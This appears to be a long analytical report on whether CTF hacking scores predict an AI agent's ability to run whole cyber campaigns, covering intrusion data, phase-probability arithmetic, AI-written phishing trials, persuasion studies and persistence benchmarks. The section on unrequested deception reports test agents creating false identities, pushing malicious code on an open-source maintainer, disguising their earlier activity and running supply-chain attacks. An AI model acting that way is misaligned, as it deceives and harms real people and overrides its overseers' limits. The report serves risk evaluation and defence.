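Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40% of its investigations and extortion in 23%. The extortion figure combines ransomware (13% of all investigations) and threats over stolen data without encryption (10%). The theft and extortion figures overlap, since 6% of all investigations involved both encryption and a threat over stolen data.

The 40% includes many cases in which intruders took passwords and network information that would help them with later steps, so it doesn't show how many achieved their aim. The true share of cases involving theft could be higher, because some intruders delete the logs that would show what they took. Verizon can't offer a comparable share for its breaches, because it counts an incident as a breach only if data was disclosed.

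In some intrusions, investigators see nothing beyond a foothold. In 2025 several groups exploited a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a platform for business software. In the cases it handled, Mandiant saw them install backdoors and look around, but nothing more. An attacker who gets this far has done most of what a boot-to-root task requires, but hasn't yet stolen the company's records or disrupted its business.

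### A deceived employee and an exploited device

Two of Mandiant's cases show how much the required phases can differ. Each account describes a group's method across several victims. Google's analysts use "UNC" and a number to name groups they can't yet link to a known attacker.

In the first half of 2025, UNC6040 telephoned employees and persuaded them to hand over credentials and authorise an attacker-controlled application that looked like a legitimate online business tool. The application could then reach the organisation's data, and in several cases the group used the service's own bulk functions to copy large datasets. The victims later received extortion notes in the name of ShinyHunters. Analysts track the extortion separately, as UNC6240, because so much time had passed since the theft.

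UNC6361 exploits known flaws in edge devices, which connect a company's network to the internet. It then moves further into the network and eventually runs REDBIKE, ransomware better known as Akira. REDBIKE encrypts files on local drives and shared folders, and deletes backup copies that Windows keeps. It can't persist by itself and needs an operator or another tool to start it, so the attackers have to keep their access until they are ready to run it.

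The table separates what Mandiant reports from what the method implies.

| Phase | Deceived employee (UNC6040, UNC6240) | Exploited device (UNC6361) |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Implied: finding people to call | Implied: finding unpatched devices |
| Resource Development | Reported: a controlled version of a real application | Implied: obtaining an exploit and the ransomware |
| Initial Access | Reported: a phone call | Reported: a known software flaw |
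| Privilege Escalation | Unnecessary if the employee's approval opens the data | Probable, to encrypt many machines |
| Persistence | Probably part of the approval, until someone revokes it | Implied: access until the ransomware runs |
| Lateral Movement | Unnecessary if the application reaches the data directly | Reported |
| Collection and Exfiltration | Reported: bulk copying | Probable, since Akira's operators publish stolen data |
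| Actions on objectives | Reported: extortion over stolen data | Reported: encryption and extortion |

The exploitation skills that CTF tasks reward would have helped UNC6361 get in and might have helped it gain further privileges. They would have helped UNC6040 little, because it needed someone who could persuade people by phone and then find the valuable data.

### Intrusions that skip phases

Other damaging intrusions also needed no exploit against the victim. Verizon describes a campaign in which attackers obtained access tokens (digital keys that let one program use another) from Drift, an application made by the company Salesloft. However they got the tokens, they used them rather than an exploit to take customers' data from Salesforce, an online platform for customer records. North Korean IT workers get in by being hired under false or stolen identities. In several of Mandiant's cases,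 they stayed undetected for more than a year.

Fast theft may not need persistence either. In August 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in Oracle E-Business Suite, which companies use to run their finances and operations. By September they were sending extortion emails claiming to have stolen documents. The documents were in the application they had broken into, so they didn't need to search the rest of the network. Mandiant reports that one of the attackers' programs downloaded further code and ran it only in memory. A restart erases such code, but that doesn't matter once the attackers have copied the files. Mandiant doesn't say how long each theft took, so the case only suggests that the attackers could have managed without lasting access. It resembles a CTF task more than the other cases do, although the attackers still had to choose the documents and move them out.

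Keeping access to a network usually matters more in espionage. UNC6201, a group that Mandiant links to China, put the BRICKSTORM backdoor on appliances that can't run the usual monitoring software. The group then used valid credentials, probably captured on a network device, to get into the servers that manage a company's virtual machines. In the pump case, an intelligence service could copy one set of drawings and leave, but to get every revision for the next two years it would need to keep its access with methods like UNC6201's.

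Different attackers can carry out different phases of an intrusion. In 30% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the attackers entered through a foothold that another group had established. Across such hand-offs, the median time between the first group's entry and the second group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant takes this as a sign that the groups now coordinate directly, with the first installing the second group's preferred tools during the initial infection. An attacker who can only break in can therefore contribute to a ransomware attack if someone else is ready to carry out the remaining phases.

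## Whether skill in one phase implies skill in the rest: the arguments

An attacker who works alone can't leave the later phases to another group. If every phase has to succeed, the chance of completing a campaign is the chance of the first phase, times the chance of the second given that the first succeeded, and so on to the last:

P(campaign) = P(phase 1) × P(phase 2, given 1) × P(phase 3, given 1 and 2) × …

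This is the usual argument against reading campaign capability into a high CTF score.

### Six phases multiplied

Suppose an AI agent is trying to steal the pump drawings. It gets the engineer to open the false form, exploits a flaw in the file server, gains administrator rights there, keeps its access, stays unnoticed and moves the drawings out. The chances in this table are made up for illustration.

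| Phase | Chance, given the earlier phases | Whole campaign if this phase alone became certain |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving a person | 0.50 | 16% |
| Exploitation | 0.95 | 9% |
| Privilege escalation | 0.95 | 9% |
| Persistence | 0.40 | 20% |
| Staying unnoticed | 0.50 | 16% |
| Exfiltration | 0.90 | 9% |

The product of the phases' success rates is about 8%. Raising both exploitation and privilege escalation from 95% to 100% increases it only to about 9%, while raising persistence from 40% to 80% doubles it to about 16%.

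If the agent's chance of success were 0.2 at both exploitation and escalation, it would complete the campaign about 0.4% of the time, so the progress from 0.2 to 0.95 multiplied its chances more than twentyfold. On this arithmetic, further gains in these CTF skills would add little, because 0.95 is already close to the maximum.

Researchers who estimate the risks of AI-assisted hacking use the same structure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine attack scenarios and multiplies the chances of the ATT&CK tactics each one needs. An earlier exercise, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), adds another factor, the chance that the attacker can access the AI model's abilities, for instance by overcoming its refusals. The pump example assumes the attacker has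 this access.

Whoever makes the estimate must also decide which phases to count. Murray and colleagues leave out a tactic if failing at it wouldn't clearly end the attack. They sometimes leave out Defense Evasion too, because the chances of success at the other tactics already reflect how well the attacker avoids detection. In the pump example, the 0.4 for persistence may already allow for defenders who find the backdoor and remove it. If so, the separate 0.5 for staying unnoticed counts some of the same failures twice. Without the 0.5, the result would be 16%.

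### Where independence fails

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that the multiplication is exact as long as each figure is the chance of success given everything that came before. This is the chain rule of probability, and it doesn't require the phases to be independent. But evaluators rarely have such figures. They mostly test each phase separately, from a clean start, and multiplying those scores is valid only if success in one phase doesn't affect the chance of success in another.

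If the six figures in the table were separate scores, the true rate for the whole campaign could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. It would be 40% if success depended mainly on how careless the firm was, so that every other phase also succeeded wherever the agent kept its access. It would be 0% if, say, the half of firms whose employees fell for the form were the same half that noticed intruders.

Success in one phase can also make a later phase harder. A backdoor gives defenders something to find, so an agent that establishes persistence may be more likely to get caught. An agent's mistakes can also carry over into later phases. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a working draft about a benchmark of longer scenarios, models commonly do well on single tasks such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, choose between branches or repair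 their own errors. The draft gives no scores, so this claim rests on Irregular's experience as a tester. Irregular also concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk. This seems backwards, since such tests would miss these failures and make a model look more capable of a campaign than it is.

Anterola and colleagues give figures for each phase of taking over a company's network that multiply to 8.4% (the resemblance to the pump example is a coincidence). But Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack of this kind in six of ten runs, and they use that 60% in their estimates of harm. They leave the sevenfold gap as an open question.

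Mismatched inputs probably explain part of the gap. The phase figures come from a scenario about ransomware against small firms, while the simulation gives every run the same route of entry. But treating entry as certain would raise the product only to about 14%. The other phase figures may simply be too low for this model, or success in different phases may be correlated, which the calculation doesn't account for.

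### Shorter routes

An agent that is bad at persistence may be able to do without it. Suppose it exploits an internet-facing server, gains administrator rights, copies the data and leaves. This route has only three of the six phases, and the chance of success is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 81%. CTF tasks test two of those three phases, so a high CTF score is quite informative about whether the agent would succeed this way.

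The Oracle thefts of 2025 suggest that real attackers skip steps. Murray and colleagues note that the Cl0p group, once known for encrypting and stealing its victims' files, increasingly steals them without encrypting them.

Having a second way in raises the chance of success much less than dropping phases does. If the agent can get in by either deceiving the engineer or exploiting a flaw, it fails to gain a foothold only when both attempts fail. If the attempts are independent, its chance of entry is 1 − (0.5 × 0.05), or 97.5%. It still has to escalate, persist, stay unnoticed and take the drawings out, so the whole campaign succeeds about 17% of the time.

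The 81% is also generous, because it is based on the assumption that a quick thief doesn't have to hide. If half of the firms would detect the theft in time to stop the copying, the figure falls to 41%. The short route also works only if the data can be reached from the server that the agent broke into, and it doesn't help a spy who needs lasting access.

### Many targets

A low success rate may not matter to an attacker with many possible victims. With an 8% chance of success per target, an agent that attacks 100 independent targets can expect about eight successes and is almost certain (over 99.9%) to get at least one. Attacking nine targets is enough to make at least one success more likely than not.

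Baseline figures from Anterola and colleagues show how much the number of attempts matters. Stealing account credentials by phishing and disrupting critical infrastructure have the same assumed success rate of 10%, but the assumed number of attempts a year is 80 million for phishing and 60 for infrastructure. Anterola and colleagues chose these numbers to fit an overall estimate of the damage from cybercrime, so the figures aren't evidence of how often such attacks happen. They also warn that with fully autonomous agents, the number of attacks might come to depend on the AI's capabilities rather than the number of criminals.

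The near-certainty of at least one success depends heavily on the assumption that the attempts are independent. Suppose all 100 firms use the same monitoring product, and the 0.5 probability of staying unnoticed reflects doubt about whether the agent can evade it. If the agent can, it has a 16% chance at each firm and will almost certainly succeed somewhere. If it can't, it will fail everywhere. The average chance per firm is still 8%, but the chance of at least one success falls to about 50%.

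Attacks on different targets also rely on the same preparation. Murray and colleagues distinguish a campaign, in which an attacker may send thousands of phishing emails, from an attack on a single target. The attacker usually writes the emails' story and sets up the malware once per campaign, so every attempt is less likely to succeed if the story is unconvincing or defenders already recognise the server or backdoor.

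Repeated attempts don't help with a phase the agent can't do at all. They also do little for an intelligence service that wants one particular firm's drawings, because a success at another firm is useless to it.

### Buying the missing phase

A human or a purchased service can handle the phase an AI agent is weak at. If the pump thieves buy a foothold, the agent no longer has to deceive anyone, and its chance of success rises from 8% to 16%. If the seller's tools also maintain the access, the chance rises to 41%. Mandiant's ransomware cases show that human attackers already divide the work this way.

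The agent in this reply still has no end-to-end campaign capability, because it depends on someone else for part of the intrusion. The dispute is over whether defenders should worry before an agent has that capability. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main risk from advanced AI is that phases which used to need a lot of time, money or expertise will need very little. They therefore looked for the bottlenecks in typical attacks, using Mandiant's data and experts' estimates of the resources each phase takes. On this view, a high CTF score matters a great deal if a gang lacks the resources for exploitation, but much less if it already has more working exploits than it can use.

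Buying a phase has its own difficulties. Murray and colleagues built a scenario for access brokers, criminals who sell ways into companies. The broker's work ends when the stolen credentials go on sale, before most of the harm occurs. To estimate that harm, they had to make assumptions about how often buyers use such credentials in a successful attack. The 16% and 41% also don't account for the risk that the thieves can't find access to this particular firm for sale, or that the access they buy doesn't work.

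### A general skill behind several phases

In the pump example, one phase improves while the others stay fixed, which may never happen in practice. Writing code, planning and using tools are useful in nearly every phase, so training that makes a model better at exploitation may also make it better at persistence and exfiltration.

Suppose a new model has a 0.98 chance of success at exploitation and at escalation, 0.7 at deception, persistence and staying unnoticed, and 0.95 at exfiltration. It would complete the campaign 31% of the time, up from 8%, though its chance in each of the two phases that CTF tasks test best rose by only three percentage points. So even if success in every phase depends on one general skill, CTF scores close to their ceiling can't show how fast that skill is growing.

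Murray and colleagues build a common cause into their calculations by making the estimated chances of success for several tactics depend on a benchmark score. They say this helps account for steps that tend to succeed together. But they rely on judgement to link scores to tactics. They had no suitable benchmark for social engineering, so they extrapolated from Cybench and from BountyBench, a set of tasks based on real software flaws. Nine security experts made the estimates for one scenario. For the other eight, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

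In the resulting estimates, AI helps most with Execution, Impact and Initial Access, though the pattern varies between scenarios. The estimates are weak evidence on whether skill in one phase implies skill in the rest, because they mostly reflect one language model's predictions of what other models are good at.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also had uneven results in early 2025. When Rodriguez and colleagues tested it on 50 private challenges, it succeeded 40% of the time on those about operational security and 6.25% of the time on those about exploiting vulnerabilities. It did better on a phase that CTF tasks usually omit than on the one they emphasise. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the operational-security challenges may have required fewer long sequences of exact commands.

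These results are evidence against assuming that a model weak at exploitation is weak in every phase. They are weaker evidence on whether the skills improve together, because the groups of challenges may differ in difficulty and the results cover only one model. To test for a common cause, evaluators would need to give several generations of models the same set of tasks, covering every phase, and see whether scores in the different phases rise together.

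### From a low score to inability

Inferring from low CTF scores that a model can't run a campaign is a separate step from inferring from high scores that it can. Suppose an agent has no chance of exploiting a flaw. It will fail at both the six-phase campaign and the quick theft from a server. But if a deceived employee can give it direct access to the data, as in UNC6040's phone calls, it needs only deception and exfiltration. Its chance of success by that route is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, whatever its CTF score.

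Developers rely on this kind of inference when they argue that a system is too weak to be dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls this an inability argument, which holds that the system poses no unacceptable risk because it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows what such an argument would look like for hacking.

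Their template starts from the claim that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it down into attack scenarios, then test tasks, then results. In the scenario they work through, a technical non-expert uses the system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. Two sets of CTF tasks, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them, stand in for the real work. If the system doesn't bring the non-expert up to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" on either set, the developer concludes that this scenario is of no concern. The conclusion about cyber risk as a whole needs several premises:

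- The developer has identified the relevant attack scenarios, including the easiest ones.
- Failing the CTF tasks means that the system wouldn't help enough in a real attack.
- The score thresholds match what attackers of different skill levels can really do.
- The tests cover the ways in which attackers would use the system, including as part of an autonomous agent.
- The testers have brought out the system's full ability, and the system hasn't deliberately underperformed.
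- Monitoring would catch new kinds of attack in time, and the developer would respond, if necessary by taking the system offline.

Goemans and colleagues list ways these can fail. Commercial pressure may tempt evaluators to choose tasks the system does badly on, scores may miss the effects of combining skills, and a state may have better training data than the testers had. Developers also have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

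The phases that CTF tasks omit are mainly a problem for the premise about attack scenarios. Goemans and colleagues reason that a system that can't enable the easiest attacks is unlikely to enable harder ones. This holds if attacks have the same order of difficulty for every attacker, but the easiest attack depends on the attacker's skills. For an agent that is persuasive but can't exploit anything, the easiest attack is to trick someone over the phone. Goemans and colleagues do name targeted phishing as a possible route to harm, and a developer could add a branch to the argument for it, with its own tests. But a developer who filled in only the branch that Goemans and colleagues work through would have no evidence about phishing.

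The template also deals mostly with systems that make attackers more skilled, and Goemans and colleagues say that it needs extending to cover larger or more frequent attacks. A system might leave a criminal no better at hacking but let them attack 100 firms in the time that ten used to take. If each attack independently had an 8% chance of success, that would raise the chance of at least one success from 57% to near certainty.

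The strongest models of 2026 mostly no longer score low on CTF tasks, so low scores can rarely be used as evidence about them. Anterola and colleagues put the top result on Cybench at about 93% and exclude the benchmark from their candidate risk indicators because it is too nearly solved. But someone could apply the same reasoning to another phase, for instance by claiming that a model with poor scores for persistence can't run a campaign. Such scores would rule out only campaigns that need persistence to succeed.

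### What each argument predicts

The chain argument and the replies to it can all be partly right, because they concern different campaigns and different attackers. A full-run success rate above the product of the separate phase scores would show that those scores were the wrong inputs, but it wouldn't refute the multiplication itself. A fair comparison needs the same model, tools and defences in the single-phase tests and in the full run.

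| Argument | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Full runs mostly fail in the model's weakest phases, and gains in exploitation alone hardly change the completion rate | Models with weak scores in necessary phases still complete full runs often |
| Errors carry over between tasks | Models fail in long runs at steps they can do from a clean start | Completion rates match or exceed the product of the separate scores |
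| Substitution | Successful AI intrusions are mostly short, with little persistence or concealment | Successful intrusions nearly always need the phases that CTF tasks omit |
| Repetition | Agents attack many targets and succeed at a few, with failures that differ between targets | The same obstacle stops the agent at every target |
| Division of labour | People or bought services handle the phases in which models test badly | AI systems handle every phase themselves, or outside help doesn't improve the results |
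| Common cause | Scores for deception, persistence and concealment rise along with CTF scores from one generation of models to the next | CTF scores rise while the other scores stay flat |
| Inability | Models with low CTF scores also fail at campaigns based on deception | A model that is poor at exploitation completes a campaign by deceiving people |

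## Experiments on getting in through people

In the pump example, the agent's 50% chance of deceiving the engineer was invented. A measured figure would be useful, because roughly a fifth of the intrusions in Verizon's and Mandiant's records begin with an attacker deceiving someone. Researchers need to test real people to measure it, since a simulated employee is only as wary as its designer makes it.

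People who know that a message is a phishing test will probably read it with unusual suspicion, so a realistic trial has to hide something from its participants. Researchers therefore seek ethical approval beforehand and normally debrief participants afterwards by telling them the truth. They also have to decide how far the deception should go. Counting clicks on a link is easy and does little harm. Collecting typed passwords or transferred money would be closer to what an attacker wants, but it puts participants at more risk.

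### A trial with 101 people

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial of AI-written spear phishing (phishing with messages tailored to the recipient). The researchers' tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to search the web for each participant and compile a profile. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an email based on it.

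The researchers recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, in exchange for a $5 gift card or donation. A university review board approved the study. Participants agreed to receive targeted marketing emails but learned only in the debriefing that the emails were phishing and that the researchers had recorded their clicks.

The researchers divided the participants at random into four groups of about 25. An ordinary spam email, toned down until email programs stopped blocking it, got clicks from 12% of its group. Emails by human experts and fully automated AI emails each got clicks from 54%, and AI emails with some human intervention got clicks from 56%.

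This is thin evidence that the AI matched the experts. Each group had about 25 people, so a measured 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The AI also wrote a closely tailored email for each person, while the experts wrote a single, much less tailored one for their whole group, offering a place in a research project. The same results appeared in a journal in June 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), which describes models from 2024 despite its date.

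### A trial with 7,741 employees

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran their experiment as part of the Technical University of Braunschweig's regular security training. A week before the first phishing email, all employees received a briefing that told them to delete suspicious messages and avoid the links. The researchers acknowledge that the briefing biases the results, but the university's administration and staff council required it. Anyone who clicked a link saw a page explaining the exercise, and everyone received a debriefing at the end.

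The simulated attacker started with only email addresses. Open models such as Llama and Gemma, running on the researchers' own machines, read up to five web pages about each person, wrote a profile, chose a fictional sender and composed the message. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 emails by hand from the same kind of information, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each.

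| Type of email | Clicks in Heiding and colleagues | Clicks in Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, from a person or template | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, by AI | – | 3.7% |
| Tailored, by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored, by a person | 54% (one email for the group) | 24.2% |
| Tailored, by AI with human help | 56% | – |

Differences between the recipients probably explain much of the gap between 54% and 10%. One trial used volunteers who expected targeted emails, and the other used employees who had just read a warning. Czybik and colleagues also cite an experiment by Weinz and colleagues with 36,699 recipients, in which generic AI-written emails got click rates above 30%, particularly at smaller companies. It is much safer to compare rates within one trial than between trials.

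In the Braunschweig trial, the human writer did more than twice as well as the models. Only 99 of the human-written emails arrived, so the 24.2% is uncertain, but even the low end of the plausible range (about 17%) is well above 10%.

Czybik and colleagues also report that AI personalisation nearly tripled the click rate compared with generic emails. But most people who received generic emails had no public information online, so the groups differed in more than the emails they received. Among the roughly 600 generic-email recipients who did have public information, click rates averaged about 6%, ranging from 3.3% to 7.6% in groups of about 100. For similar recipients, personalisation probably came closer to doubling the click rate than tripling it.

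The models' main advantage was cost, at about $0.03 per email. Writing all 3,310 tailored emails by hand, at seven minutes each, would have taken nearly 400 hours. That saving matters a great deal to a criminal with thousands of addresses. An intelligence service targeting one pump engineer can easily spare seven minutes, and on these figures it would do better with a human writer.

The researchers describe their result as a conservative lower bound, since they used small models and shallow web searches. A stronger model would probably write better emails. But the university set its spam filter to let every message through, which a real attacker can't arrange. A real campaign with the same emails could easily do worse than 10%.

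### When personal details help

The Braunschweig employees with the most public information were the least likely to click on the tailored emails, with a click rate of about 6% compared with 12% to 13% for the others. This is odd if personalisation works by adding details. When the models had more material, they rephrased more of it and carried slightly less of the profile over into the email. These employees may also have been more wary in general, although their lower click rate on generic emails was not statistically significant.

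Another possibility is that extra details give the writer more chances to get something wrong. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the United States for their job title, responsibilities, a coworker's first name and a shared project. GPT-4o then wrote each person eight phishing emails at four levels of detail, the lowest of which mentioned only the workplace. With each added level, the emails' convincingness rating rose by 2.4 points out of 100, and the odds that a participant would say they'd open the link rose by 28%. The odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest.

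Participants said that an email seemed credible when its details matched their role and routine, and suspicious when the details were wrong or vague. They knew throughout that they were judging simulated phishing, so their answers can't be used to estimate a realistic click rate. Francia and colleagues chose this design because sending people deceptive emails that name their real colleagues could harm the recipients and their workplaces. That risk makes the kind of phishing most useful against a careful target among the hardest to test in the field.

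Studies of persuasion disagree in a similar way. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts one study in which messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive with another in which personalisation had only small effects.

### From a click to a foothold

A click alone usually gives an attacker very little. To get a foothold in the pump firm, the attacker would also need the engineer to run the attacker's code or type in a working password. The attack would then have to get past the firm's other protections, such as a second login step, without anyone raising the alarm in time.

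Some study designs separate these outcomes. *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a student thesis about a simulated phishing campaign at a professional-services firm, distinguishes clicking from completing the action the email was meant to produce. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) describes a hypothetical university that copies its own website and counts the employees who use the false login form. The university also trains a language model on its employees' correspondence, which shows that realism can conflict with privacy.

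Suppose one in ten of the 330 people who clicked on tailored AI emails in Braunschweig would have entered a working password. The attacker would have 33 accounts and might need only one. But if the attacker needed one particular engineer's account, the chance of getting it would be about 1%. Sending more emails also gives more people a chance to report the campaign. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where Czybik works, advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts and to apply containment measures.

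These phishing trials also measure the response to a single written message. UNC6040, the group that telephoned employees, had to keep a conversation going with someone who could ask questions or become suspicious halfway through. A model that writes excellent emails could still be bad at such a conversation.

### Persuasion in conversation

The evidence on how well models persuade people over several messages is better, though it comes from studies with honest aims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants consented, but the researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI.

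In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position, discussed it in a text chat for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, changed participants' views more than any group of human persuaders did. They led ordinary members of the public by 8.2 percentage points and elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, by 4.6. After two further coaching sessions, with access to the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

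When the researchers made the AI write at about human speed and length, it lost its advantage and tied with the coached debaters. It normally sent almost 300 words in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with persuasion.

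In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers raised it by about 7p.

A wary employee is in a very different position from these participants, who were paid to have the conversation. The AI asked them for nothing that broke a rule, and giving away part of a £1 bonus cost them little. An employee who gets an unexpected request for access can ignore it, ask a colleague or ring the supposed sender on a known number. The AI also didn't have to pose as a particular person or defend a false identity. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders were strangers to the participants, and that the results may not extend to people who already know and trust each other.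 An attacker posing as an engineer's manager would be imitating that kind of relationship.

The AI's advantage may also shrink in an attack, because someone pretending to be a colleague would look strange sending 300 words in a second, and a phone call is limited to the speed of speech. Even so, the persuasive ability of a coached debating champion would probably be enough for an attacker.

The study's other results are more worrying for defenders. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. The AI's average effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That decline is reassuring about political opinions, but an attacker may need someone to approve only one request, even if the person regrets it the next day.

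### Deception that nobody asked for

In July 2026, AI agents tried to deceive real people during a hacking test at AISI. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a challenge 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against malicious hacking. OpenAI says the agents were told to attack the simulated networks and retrieve a flag, with no explicit rules about how they could use the internet.

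In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under another name.

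The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent people messages and files, some of them harmful. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but judged that in several cases the agent came close to succeeding and that human vigilance made the difference.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution, which may have pushed them towards forbidden ones. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also acted this way in runs where they had what they needed. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks on real targets entirely unsurprising, given the open internet access and missing filters. AISI is more cautious about interpreting the attacks, since it can't be certain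 when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

AISI then built a test for this behaviour in which other models simulated the internet and everyone on it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the September results. In 29.2% of runs, GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra's actions included deceiving developers with false identities and posting comments from false accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, and when an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, it sometimes treated that as approval.

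Prohibiting internet use in the instructions greatly reduced the behaviour. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, relays AISI figures that OpenAI published when it launched the model. The behaviour appeared in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet use, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it. The 12% and the 29.2% probably come from different selections of scenarios, so they don't show an increase over time. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI says some of the behaviour may have occurred because the model detected that it was in a simulation.

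### Willingness and skill

These rates mostly measure a model's propensity to deceive (how often it chooses to) rather than its skill (how often the deception works). A criminal can instruct a model to deceive an engineer, so how often it does so unasked matters little if it follows the instruction. GPT-5.5's rate of zero therefore doesn't show that it would be bad at phishing, and the drop from 60 runs to 2 doesn't show that a prohibition made Astra less persuasive.

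The simulated attacks require some skill, since a run counted only if the model completed the attack. But Astra was deceiving other language models, and a real maintainer might have been harder to fool. The July incident involved real people, and the deception failed. It still showed that a model could plan and sustain a deception across several identities without a script, which the phishing trials never tested. One maintainer's refusal is far too little evidence to estimate how often such an attempt would succeed.

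AISI has continued to study the propensity question. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes an evaluation that uses 100 simulated scenarios to measure whether a model given a hacking challenge will attack people unconnected to the challenge.

### Comparing deception with CTF scores

None of these trials compared how the same set of models performed on CTF tasks and at deceiving real people. The 3CB benchmark includes phishing alongside its hacking tasks, but its simulated target opens every link. The agents in AISI's July incident were working on a flag task when they turned to deception, but they approached too few people to give a success rate.

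Separate studies have tested a few of the same models on hacking and persuasion. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the models that solved old CTF challenges in under an hour for Sperisen and colleagues, and it was the most consistently persuasive model in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. GPT-5.4, which the same experiments tested as a persuader, had an average pass rate of 52.4% on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Some models can evidently do well at both, but showing that the two skills improve together would require results from weaker models too. Persuading someone to support a policy is also different from tricking them into handing over a password.

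Researchers could compare CTF scores with click rates directly by repeating the Braunschweig trial with emails from several models whose scores are known. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between click rates of 10% and 12% at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 3,800 recipients per model, which is nearly the number of Braunschweig employees for whom the original researchers found public information.

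## Experiments on keeping a foothold

When the pump engineer opens the false speaker's form, the attacker's code runs on one laptop, and ordinary events can end that access within the hour. Restarting the laptop erases code held only in memory, and a dropped connection closes the attacker's session. If the attacker logged in with a stolen password instead, the firm may change that password. CyberDefenders' *What Is Persistence in Cybersecurity?* adds a harder case, in which defenders find and remove the original malware.

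A solver captures the same flag whether its access to the target is brief or lasting. Some newer benchmarks also don't require lasting access. *ExploitGym*, which tests whether agents can turn a software flaw into a working attack, requires a concrete impact such as running code or reading a forbidden file. An agent can do either through a shell (a command line on the target) that closes a moment later.

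Help Net Security's *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (2026) reports that researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reviewed 111 studies and found the least research on persistence, with five studies. One of those five concerned instructions planted in a web agent's memory, which is quite different from keeping access to a company's computers. The reviewers would count a persistence test as a success only if the agent can verifiably get back in and the testers have verified the clean-up.

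### How CyberPersistBench tests a foothold

*CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, September 2026) starts roughly where a CTF task stops. Each of its 203 tasks gives an AI agent restricted rights on a machine that is already compromised. In most tasks, the agent gets a harmless test program, the canary, and must use a particular system feature to keep it running. In the others, it must keep a login working. The rules forbid the agent to break into anything else.

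When the agent submits its work, an automatic checker cancels the access the agent started with, kills the canary, restarts services, and finally restarts the machine or rebuilds the container. The agent is told that its foothold must outlast changes like these, but not the exact sequence or the checks.

After each disruption, the checker issues a new random value that the canary must report, so an old log entry can't pass as evidence that the canary is still running. The checker also traces what started the canary, which rules out a program that the agent left running in a loop. Finally, the machine's legitimate services must still work.

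The benchmark groups its tasks by what brings the access back.

| Category | What brings the access back | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and authentication | The system still accepts a login or key | 25 |
| Services | A service manager restarts the program | 24 |
| Scheduled and event triggers | A timer or event starts the program | 27 |
| Startup autoload | The program starts with the machine, a user session or another program | 27 |
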